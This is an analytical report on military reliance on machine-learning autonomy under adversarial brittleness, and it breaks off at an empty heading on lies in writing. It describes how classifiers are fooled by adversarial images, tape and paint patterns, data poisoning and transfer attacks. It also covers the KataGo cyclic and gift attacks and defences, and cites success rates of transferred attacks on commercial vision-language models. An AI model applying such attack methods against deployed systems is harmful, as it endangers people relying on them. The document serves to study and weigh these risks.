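# What adversarial brittleness implies for strategic reliance on military autonomy

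## The dispute and the ideas it depends on

Armed forces use machine learning to pick out vehicles in drone video, help drones navigate and speed up decisions about what to strike. Machine-learning software gets its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions. It can do well in its owner's tests and still fail on inputs that an opponent has chosen or altered, a tendency called adversarial brittleness. Defence planners therefore have to decide how far a force should depend on machines that the enemy may know how to fool.

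Some analysts conclude that people must make any decision where a mistake would be fatal or irreversible. Others reply that enemies have always fooled soldiers and commanders too, and that a force with varied machines and quick software updates can tolerate adversarial brittleness.

### Programmed rules and trained classifiers

Weapons that can fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot are decades old. In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lists the Phalanx gun that protects warships, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot missile batteries and the Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area looking for a target. Aegis and Patriot run on IF-THEN rules written by engineers. Under one such rule, the system might treat an object as hostile if it approaches above a certain speed and sends no friendly signal. Such systems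 have killed the wrong people, and decoys can fool them, but an engineer can later find the rule that was triggered and see why.

Developers train a classifier by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. Given a new picture, it computes a score for every label and reports the label with the highest score. Nobody wrote the resulting rule or can reliably work it out from the numbers. Testing covers only a sample of the pictures the classifier might meet, because even a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. A system is unverifiable when no test, inspection or proof available today can establish how it will behave on inputs outside the tests.

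An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, usually in a way that would not mislead a person. The philosopher David Danks collected well-known cases in an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The essay's latest references date from 2018. Slight changes to an image made a classifier label a turtle as a rifle, and a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car swerve into the wrong lane or run a stop sign. Danks stresses that these alterations may look like random noise but are not, because the attacker has to calculate the pixel changes and place the tape carefully.

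A much simplified classifier shows why the calculation matters. Suppose it takes 10,000 pixels as input, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and labels the image "turtle" as long as a weighted sum of them stays above zero. Every weight has size 0.01, and half are positive and half negative. Random changes of 0.01 to every pixel typically move the sum by only about 0.01, because most cancel out. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can change every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the sum, which then falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times as far. To a person, the picture looks much the same either way. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes that all push the same way can add up in them too.

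An exploit is a repeatable way of making a particular system fail. It can work through altered pictures or through deceptive objects, signals, data or code. ARI gives particular attention to data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the training pictures so that the classifier learns a mistake before deployment. An attacker without access to the target model can build an exploit on another model and hope for transfer, meaning that the exploit also works on the target.

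### Ordinary error, unfamiliar conditions and attack

Every classifier makes some ordinary errors, meaning mistakes under the conditions it was trained for. It may mistake a tractor for a tank in poor light, and its owner can estimate how often by testing it on new pictures of the same kind. Performance can also collapse when conditions change, even without an enemy involved.

The Pentagon's Project Maven ran into this in Ukraine. The programme began in 2017 with software that searched drone video for objects and was trained on images from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. According to ARI, Maven proved of little use for monitoring refugee movements after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview about her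 book on Maven, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the software had not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The American targeting team therefore gathered more satellite imagery, pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and retrained the software overnight. It then began to find objects in the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv. The two accounts differ on what the software was looking for, and they are not independent, because ARI's source is another interview with Manson.

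The snow that caused Maven trouble occurred naturally and did not change after the software learned to cope with it. In adversarial brittleness, an opponent can study the system, choose an input that suits him and choose another after a repair. The two can overlap, since an enemy may deliberately draw a system into conditions it never trained for. The terms overlap too. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses "brittleness" alone for the rapid decline in performance outside the training data, including declines caused by changes that a person would expect to be irrelevant. Its example, which like Maven's involves no attacker, is a weapon that trained on many landscapes, was field-tested only in temperate Europe and then underperforms in the tropics.

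### People and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This definition is close to the Pentagon's wording, though *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what the term means. Analysts usually describe the human role by its relation to a "loop" of finding, deciding and firing. A human in the loop must approve each engagement, a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene, and with a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. ARI points out that the critical quantity is the time between the system's failure and a person's correction.

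The labels describe how a weapon is being used at a given moment better than they describe the weapon itself. Phalanx, in service since 1980, normally works under an operator's direct control, but the operator switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop the loop language altogether because he thinks it suggests continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. He worked on the Pentagon's current autonomy policy and favours more autonomy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want tighter regulation but make a similar complaint. They note that a loitering munition may move between human-authorised and machine-executed attack during its use, so a fixed label is a poor guide to how it behaves.

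Their objections make it useful to separate human review from human control. In human review, a person checks a machine's output before anyone acts on it. Human control is broader and includes deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon, and being able to stop it. Manson has heard it argued that in a war in the western Pacific, once civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, a commander could treat everything in it as hostile and send in weapons that recognise ships only roughly. Nobody would review the individual targets, but the commander would still have exercised a good deal of control.

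The dispute is sharpest over critical functions: selecting a target, applying force to it, or any other step whose error nobody can undo.

### From use to reliance

Strategic reliance is dependence so great that the system's failure would change the outcome of a campaign or war, because no substitute is ready. A headquarters that uses software to sort its drone video does not strategically rely on it if analysts could take the work back next week.

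Militaries have understandable reasons for moving towards reliance on autonomy. Manson gives an example from Maven's early days, when five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. It also reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Software could do that work faster and with fewer people, and could keep a drone working after jamming has cut its link to the operator.

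American dependence is deepest in the software that helps people find and choose targets. Maven began as a video-search tool and is now a digital map of the battlefield that takes in about 179 data feeds, by Manson's figure. Every US combatant command has it, and in March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the department's plans. In the war with Iran, American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, as Manson recalls, about 6,000 in the first ten days. Maven supported that campaign, and Anthropic's language model Claude sped up the steps around target selection. ARI cites reports that staff without such tools could not have kept up the pace. If so, the military can't readily go back to its old way of working and keep that pace, though the reports don't show whether a slower campaign would have ended differently.

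Weapons that carry out an entire attack on their own have lagged behind. Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the American drones designed for it. Maven's algorithms, retrained on pictures of Chinese vessels, could recognise a Chinese destroyer only some of the time. CSIS finds that no country has fielded a drone that can plan its route, find its target and strike entirely on its own, and names Russia's V2U as the closest. The same paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, so it seems to use "autonomous" in both a stricter and a looser sense.

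Plans for military autonomy are more advanced than the hardware. The American commander in the Pacific, Samuel Paparo, has spoken of a "hellscape" of autonomous and other craft that would hold off a Chinese invasion of Taiwan for about a month while other forces arrived and diplomats worked. This plan comes close to deliberate strategic reliance, because if the autonomous craft failed in the first days and nothing else could fill the gap, the time for reinforcement and diplomacy would be lost.

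The Pentagon has also sought far more money for autonomy. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the wider request for drone and counter-drone technology at $74 billion. Congress decides how much of the requested money to grant.

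On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, and *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would set up its own component. The command is still being planned, though it has a staff. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and a first working capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if the legislation does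 not pass.

The administration has also tried to protect its access to the models it depends on. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars AI companies from withdrawing a model that the military has deployed, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The Pentagon had earlier blacklisted Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The rule stops a company from suddenly withdrawing a system that a force relies on, but it doesn't protect that system from an enemy who has found an exploit.

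### The argument for restriction

Danks and ARI both argue for keeping people in the decision. The fullest version of their case has four premises:

1. Enemies can find exploits in trained systems.
2. The resulting failures are shared: one cause can make many units fail at once.
3. People fail differently, so an input that fools the machine will usually not fool a person.
4. Human review will catch the errors that such inputs cause.

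Therefore people should make the decision in critical functions.

Danks supports the first premise by pointing out that militaries most want to send machines to enemy-held ground, where soldiers face the most danger. The enemy also has the most control over what a sensor sees there, and the most time to prepare it. ARI adds that the attacker may be a rival state's intelligence service, with the resources to study a system at length. The second premise follows because a thousand drones may carry copies of one model, and an input that fools one copy will tend to fool the others.

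The third and fourth premises are easy to confuse. A person may be able to see that the turtle is a turtle and still never look at the picture, or have no time to object. Danks hopes that people working with the machine will recognise an attack, but admits that intelligence systems handle too much data for anyone to check it all, and that some sensors discard the original image before a person could see it. ARI expects a human on the loop to rubber-stamp the machine's decisions under pressure, so it wants a human in the loop with some guaranteed time to think. GZERO Media's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer Podcast* (2026), another interview with Manson, describes operators already clicking through AI recommendations with little ability to question them.

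### The argument for reliance

The opposing case is more scattered, and its supporters tend to defend one part of it at a time. Put together, it runs:

1. People are deceivable too.
2. Differently built systems will not all fail on the same input, so diversity limits shared failure.
3. Software updates can close an exploit before the enemy gains much from it.
4. Restriction gives up speed, scale and the ability to fight through jamming.

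Therefore restriction costs more than it saves.

Danks states the first premise as an objection to his own view: intelligence services have always had to cope with deception and misinformation. He answers that no ordinary trick would lead an intelligence officer to mistake a turtle for a rifle. That establishes that different tricks fool people and machines, which is the third premise for restriction, but not which of them an enemy can fool more easily. Comparing them requires a measure of deceivability, which is how often and how repeatably an enemy can make a person or a machine reach a false conclusion, and with how few resources.

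The diversity premise depends on the distinction between redundancy and design diversity. Redundancy means having more than one unit or channel for the same task, whether or not they are alike. Manson describes this logic behind both small satellites and a secret American project to turn jet skis into drone boats: the enemy can destroy some of them and the rest carry on. Design diversity is redundancy in which the channels are built differently so that they will not fail on the same inputs. A hundred jet skis with identical software are redundant but lack design diversity. Procurement favors shared systems because they are easier to run. CSIS complains that each American service and each drone maker builds its own control software, and recommends a common layer for all of them. However, the separate software might offer some protection against shared failure.

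Hegseth has given the update premise something like official standing. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in the speech announcing the command, he said the lesson from Ukraine was that a force needs a system built to adapt, and promised to let troops, engineers and entrepreneurs "learn, adapt, and rapidly iterate". Whether rapid adaptation is enough protection depends on repair time, which runs from an exploit's first use to a tested fix in the units that need it. An enemy may also hold a reserve exploit, one discovered or planted in peacetime and kept secret for war, in which case the defender cannot start the repair until the fighting has begun.

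CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. Horowitz reaches a similar conclusion, but he bases the case for autonomous weapons on testing before use and on a commander who is accountable for the decision to use force, rather than on human gullibility or varied designs.

The two arguments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. People can be easy to deceive and still fail on different inputs from machines, so an enemy would have to deceive both to defeat a system that people review. A planner could accept that every trained system has exploits and still choose reliance if repairs arrive quickly enough and the fleet is varied enough. Expecting repairs to come too late is a reason to prefer restriction only if human reviewers would notice the error in time to stop it.

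## Why an exploitable flaw is worse than the same average error rate

Every weapon fails sometimes, and armies plan for it. A force that expects one shell in twenty to be a dud fires a few extra. The same approach works for a classifier that errs on 5 per cent of its inputs, as long as nobody is choosing those inputs.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

Average-case performance is how well a system does on the inputs it normally receives, weighted by how often each occurs. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. A test on a random sample of pictures measures the average case, but an opponent who can influence what the system sees will push it towards the worst case.

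Take a classifier that misreads 1 picture in 1,000. The enemy finds a paint pattern that makes it misread a tank nine times out of ten, and has time to paint 40 per cent of his tanks. Write *e* for the ordinary error rate, *q* for the share of tanks that carry the pattern and *s* for how often the pattern works. The overall failure rate is then

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*e* = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.001 ≈ 0.36

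The classifier now misreads 36 per cent of the tanks, and almost none of those misreadings are ordinary errors. A better model that halved *e* would lower that rate by only 0.03 of a percentage point. The rate depends almost entirely on *q* and *s*, which the enemy is working to raise.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned small games by playing against themselves, removing some of their legal moves either at random or as an adversary chose. In simplified poker, the adversary's removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones when the game had 50 possible states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Longer training did not help the programs recover. The wider gap in the larger game is notable, but these multiples won't carry over to weapons, because few real enemies can delete an opponent's options.

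### A fleet of identical drones

Suppose a force owns 1,000 drones, and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing from a fault such as a bad motor. On average 50 fail. If the failures are independent, the total stays close to that average. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, and the chance of losing 100 or more drones is less than one in a billion.

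Now suppose that the motors are perfect but all 1,000 drones run the same software, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy holds an exploit that works on all of them. The expected loss is still 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 drones, but the force will lose either none or all 1,000. The standard deviation is about 218 drones.

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a weak link between failures matters. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two drones' failures, the variance of the number lost (the square of the standard deviation) is

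*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *n* is the number of drones and *p* the chance that any one fails. With 1,000 drones, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 7 to about 23, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 69.

Whether the shared risk is worse depends on what the force needs. A commander who must have 960 working drones and can't buy more would prefer the fleet with the software flaw, which provides them 95 per cent of the time, while the fleet with bad motors does so only about 8 per cent of the time. But a planner can solve the motor problem by buying spares, since about 1,080 drones would almost always leave 1,000 working. Spare drones with the flawed software would fail along with the rest, so the chance of losing everything stays at one in twenty however many the force buys. A force that has a substitute ready can tolerate that risk, but one that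 strategically relies on its drones would much rather lose 50 in every war than all of them in one war out of twenty.

The example also assumes that the enemy can present the exploit to every drone and that it always works. A painted decoy in one field fools only the drones that fly over it. If the exploit instead reaches half the fleet and works 60 per cent of the time, the force loses 300 drones, which is still far more than it would lose to independent motor failures.

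### Why test scores do not reveal the difference

In ordinary tests, the fleet with the software flaw would look better than the fleet with bad motors, because nobody triggers the flaw and every drone works. For a fairer comparison, suppose two fleets have the same 5 per cent rate of ordinary errors, but one also has a hidden exploitable flaw. Both would score about 95 per cent, and more tests of the same kind would measure that score more precisely without revealing the flaw.

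A classifier can score perfectly on a test and still have an exploitable flaw. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. A million correctly labelled pictures in a row therefore suggest a failure rate below 3 in a million, but only for pictures drawn in the same way as the test set. If the classifier fails on one such picture in a trillion, a test of a million has about a one-in-a-million chance of including a failure, but an enemy needs to find only one to exploit.

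Adding more drones to the test doesn't help much either. Flying 1,000 of them past the same decoy tests the motors 1,000 times but the software close to once, because every drone runs identical software and receives nearly the same input.

Testers can instead play the enemy and search for exploits. This can prove that a flaw exists but can't rule one out, because a better-funded enemy may find an exploit the testers missed. The 5 per cent chance in the drone example is therefore a judgement about the enemy and can't be calculated from the system's test score.

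### A superhuman Go program with a beginner's blind spot

The classifier that mistook a turtle for a rifle dates from 2018 or earlier, and classifiers have improved a great deal since. Systems may fail on chosen inputs because they aren't yet very good, in which case the problem will fade as they improve. The board game Go is a good test of this possibility, because Go programs have been far better than people for years.

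In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to enclose more territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of search steps per move, called visits, determines how far KataGo looks ahead. The version that researchers first attacked outplays the best humans with roughly 128 or more visits per move.

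Go should also favour the defender, because an attacker can only make legal moves, and a program that has played millions of games against a strong opponent should already have faced most good attacks.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker couldn't read KataGo's internal numbers, but it could give KataGo's network any position and see the response. It used these responses to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves. The attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

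The first attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too soon and ending the game while it was behind on points. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the same attack lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a different flaw. With KataGo searching at 4,096 visits per move, the new attacker won 95.7 per cent of games against the repaired version and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. In five positions where KataGo had gone wrong, it did not find a correct move even with a billion visits.

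The new attack is called cyclic because it depends on a ring of stones. The attacker places a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often changes its estimate just one move before the capture. A supervisor who relied on the program's confidence would have had no useful warning.

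The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. No single scale of ability can therefore rank KataGo, the attacker and the novice.

Finding the cyclic attack took about a million practice games, compared with the roughly 57 million that KataGo played in training. The attack took 2,223 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. A hundred of those processors could do the same work in a little over three weeks, and a state could easily afford them.

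People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help against a KataGo bot that outsiders had set up, the strongest on that server at the time. He won 14 games out of 15, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would expect to beat anyone. Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, needed a two-stone head start in his own favour when he beat KataGo in July 2026. That was the first time anyone had beaten the program in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). The versions of KataGo differ, so the comparison is loose, but exploiting the program's flaw was far easier than outplaying it.

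Before 2022, KataGo had a nearly ideal test record. It had played tens of millions of training games, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it for about three years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws.

### Attempts to remove the flaw

After the attack became public, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The first trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

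KataGo learned to beat the attacks it was trained against, but new attackers beat every defended version. The table gives some of the results, with the original attack at 10 per cent of KataGo's training compute. This share is smaller than in the earlier paper because Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of KataGo's compute.

| Target | Attack | Target's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the target's |
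|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the same series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
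| Same | Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | New attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. It leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating a position then stops KataGo from recapturing. The others are variations on the original trick. A person who learned to stop one would almost certainly stop the rest, but KataGo had to learn the variations more or less separately.

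The defences did help. The separately trained attacker in the last row won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The attacks were also harder for humans. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the newer cyclic attacks at 512 visits, and never managed the gift attack at 256 visits or more. The attack with the larger ring was easier, succeeding on the third try at 4,096 visits.

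The nine rounds also give some support to the case for reliance. Training KataGo against known attacks took 282 processor-days in total, while finding the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Repairing a known exploit can therefore take much less compute than finding it. But a defender who wants to find exploits before the enemy does must also do the search, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the overall balance favours the attacker.

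The transformer experiment bears most directly on whether better systems will still have this problem. At 65,536 visits the transformer played at about the level of a top professional, yet an attacker adapted to it won 78 per cent of games. During training, both the transformer and a conventional network became more vulnerable to the original cyclic attack as they became stronger at ordinary Go. The researchers suspect that the training method is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never need to learn about positions it doesn't create.

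None of the defended programs met a standard that Tseng and colleagues call human robustness. A system fails this standard if it reaches a point where an all-knowing observer could hand the decision to a person of ordinary skill, who would reliably and deliberately do much better. In these games an amateur could do much better nearly every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring. This supports the premise that people and machines fail on different inputs, but it is weaker support for human review, because the all-knowing observer does the hard part of deciding when a person should step in.

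### Newer evidence on size and strength

The most encouraging recent result comes from image classifiers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that each tenfold increase in a model's size cuts the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. The rate falls from nearly 50 per cent for a small model to under 15 per cent for the largest. However, these attacks were random disturbances, masks and standard sets of corrupted or unusual pictures. They mostly show how a classifier copes with unfamiliar conditions, such as snow in Ukraine. They don't show how it would fare against a capable enemy who searches for that particular model's weak points.

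Results for language models are mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that larger models reach a robustness target with relatively less defensive training, while *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that robustness doesn't necessarily rise with size.

The KataGo project moved its main training run to transformers in August and September 2026, and reports that the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. Its ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they measure average-case strength against similarly trained opponents. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against cyclic attacks. They may no longer have the flaw, but their higher ratings are no evidence of that, because the versions that lost to a beginner-level attacker also had superhuman ratings.

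### How far a board game can stand in for a battlefield

The biggest difference between the Go experiments and war is how much the attacker can practice. The attacking program played about a million games against an exact copy of its target, with no penalty for losing. A wartime enemy may have no copy of the target system and few chances to experiment. It may lose equipment or lives in a failed attempt, and even a successful one may alert the defender. Go moves are also exact, whereas dust, distance or an unexpected camera angle can spoil a decoy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

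But an enemy needs that much practice only to discover an exploit. Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from game records and used it on someone else's bot, which had not been used to train the attacker. An enemy who captures a working drone or steals its software can likewise practise in private, then send his troops only instructions for painting a vehicle. The Go results therefore apply most to weapons whose software an enemy can buy, copy or capture, and less to those he first meets in combat.

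## Whether people are as easy to deceive as machine classifiers

A novice beat the adversarial program that defeated the Go engine KataGo, but nobody has run a million practice games to find a way to fool the novice. People also have blind spots, which armies have long exploited. If a machine is no easier to fool than the sentry or analyst it replaces, its adversarial brittleness is a reason to use it carefully, but not to prefer the person.

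"No easier to fool" can mean several things, because deceivability has at least five parts:

- the success rate, or the share of attempts that leave the observer with a false belief
- the cost to the deceiver, including the work of finding the trick
- repeatability, meaning the chance that a trick which fooled one observer will fool the next
- whether the victim notices that something is wrong
- how quickly the victim learns, so that the trick stops working

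Most experiments measure only how often a deception succeeds, but a trick with a high success rate can still be of little use in war if it is hard to use widely. A man in a stolen uniform might talk his way past half the sentries he meets, but he needs the right accent and a good story, and he can only be in one place. A paint pattern with the same success rate against cameras can go on every vehicle the enemy owns.

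It also matters why the observer is wrong, because replacing the observer can correct a misreading but can't supply information that the sensor never collected. A good dummy tank, seen only through a thermal camera from several kilometres away, will fool any person or machine that depends on that camera. The turtle images did contain the necessary information, but the classifier misread it.

### Altered pictures shown to people

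An attacker can calculate an adversarial picture from a classifier's internal numbers, but nobody can read the equivalent numbers out of a brain. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore designed alterations to fool ten classifiers at once and tested whether the effect transferred to people. Before designing the alterations, they added a step that blurred each picture roughly as the eye does. They showed each altered picture to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of flashing patterns, and participants chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, they also added the same alterations upside down, which made the pictures equally messy but removed the effect on classifiers.

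The alterations had a weak effect on people. In the cat and dog group, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the upside-down control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, with an added error of 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. The attack succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time against two classifiers that the attackers had not used to design the pictures.

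Most of the effect on people depended on limited time. Elsayed and colleagues found that people with unlimited time generally still named the original object. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat and dog task, participants made errors on 13.5 per cent of altered pictures and 8.9 per cent of controls. The researchers acknowledge that the alterations may have covered useful parts of the image. Slight evidence also suggests that people notice something is wrong. Participants in Elsayed and colleagues' 2018 experiment tended to take longer over altered pictures, although the delay was statistically reliable in only two of the comparisons.

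Veerabadran and colleagues then tried much fainter changes with no time limit. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one picture and asked, for instance, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants. In one of them, with changes of only 2 brightness steps out of 255, people picked the version that the attack favoured 52 per cent of the time, while a classifier not used to create the attack did so 85.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The changes therefore influenced human judgement slightly, but even at 16 steps people made few errors when asked what a picture showed.

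These comparisons somewhat favour people, because the attackers knew a great deal about classifiers but had only a rough substitute for human vision. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used a better substitute: classifiers hardened by adversarial training, in which developers include attacked pictures in the training set. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Alterations designed on an ordinary classifier barely affected their answers, while alterations of the same size designed on a hardened one changed about 90 per cent of them. The researchers could also get people to choose a particular animal 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

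This experiment is the best laboratory evidence that the methods that deceive machines can also deceive people, and it rules out the idea that human vision is immune. But the changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as the hardened classifiers, and ordinary classifiers are more sensitive still. The larger changes may not have fooled anyone, because if a computer paints enough of a frog into a photograph of a dog, a person who answers "frog" may be describing the new picture accurately. The attacker also controlled every pixel on the viewer's screen, and an enemy painting a lorry would not have that control.

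Another experiment that often comes up in this debate tested whether people could guess a classifier's answers. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people strange patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects. Asked to pick out the classifier's label from a pair that included a random alternative, people chose correctly 74 per cent of the time. A 2020 reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance once the choice of pictures and labels was controlled. Even the higher figure would not show that the patterns had deceived people because, as Zhou and Firestone point out, people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, while the classifier has to pick a label.

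### Comparisons with current models

The classifiers in those experiments are old, and today's vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are much more capable. How people compare with these models on ordinary pictures depends on how long the people can look. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 960 picture questions to 153 people and 20 models. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question got 66.9 per cent right, and 13 of the models beat them. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0 per cent right, and only 6 models beat them. Even then, every model correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people got wrong, many of them about tiny details in large images. An argument that relies on human eyesight therefore has to specify how long the operator can look.

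People can be far harder to deceive than machines when the images are chosen to fool machines. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) used a font that draws one phrase in thin outlines on top of another in soft shading. Ten people read both phrases in 96 per cent of the images. Six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually read the outlined phrase, but none read the shaded one in more than 1 per cent of images, even when told where to look. Making such an image takes no more effort than typing a sentence. A system's owner who knows about the trick can also undo it easily. When the images were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, all six models read the shaded phrase at least 93 per cent of the time.

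In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) used an automated search to alter pictures and written instructions, with changes such as blur, fog and misspellings, until one of four open models failed to draw a box around the requested object. Online workers then attempted a sample of the same tasks. On a scale from 0 for no overlap with the correct box to 1 for a perfect match, people averaged 0.47 to 0.54 and the models 0.01 to 0.24. People also declined between a quarter and two-fifths of the tasks as unclear or unworkable. Counting all of those as zero lowers the human scores to between 0.30 and 0.42, still above every model's score.

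Both tests started from inputs built to defeat machines. They show that an attacker can find pictures that are hard for the model but manageable for people. A similar search aimed at people might find the opposite. Classic optical illusions mislead people, yet *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that models often give the physically correct answer to them, possibly because the models remember the famous figures. However, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) found that two models from one developer reported many of the illusions as people do, and kept doing so after being told the truth. Knowing that two lines are equal doesn't make them look equal to a person either, but a person can distrust the impression and measure the lines.

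The leading commercial models remain vulnerable to transferred attacks. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7 per cent against five of them, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), human judges confirmed that altered pictures had misled GPT-5 in 92 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 62 per cent. The judges assessed the models' answers, so these percentages do not measure how easily people are deceived.

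### Lies in writing

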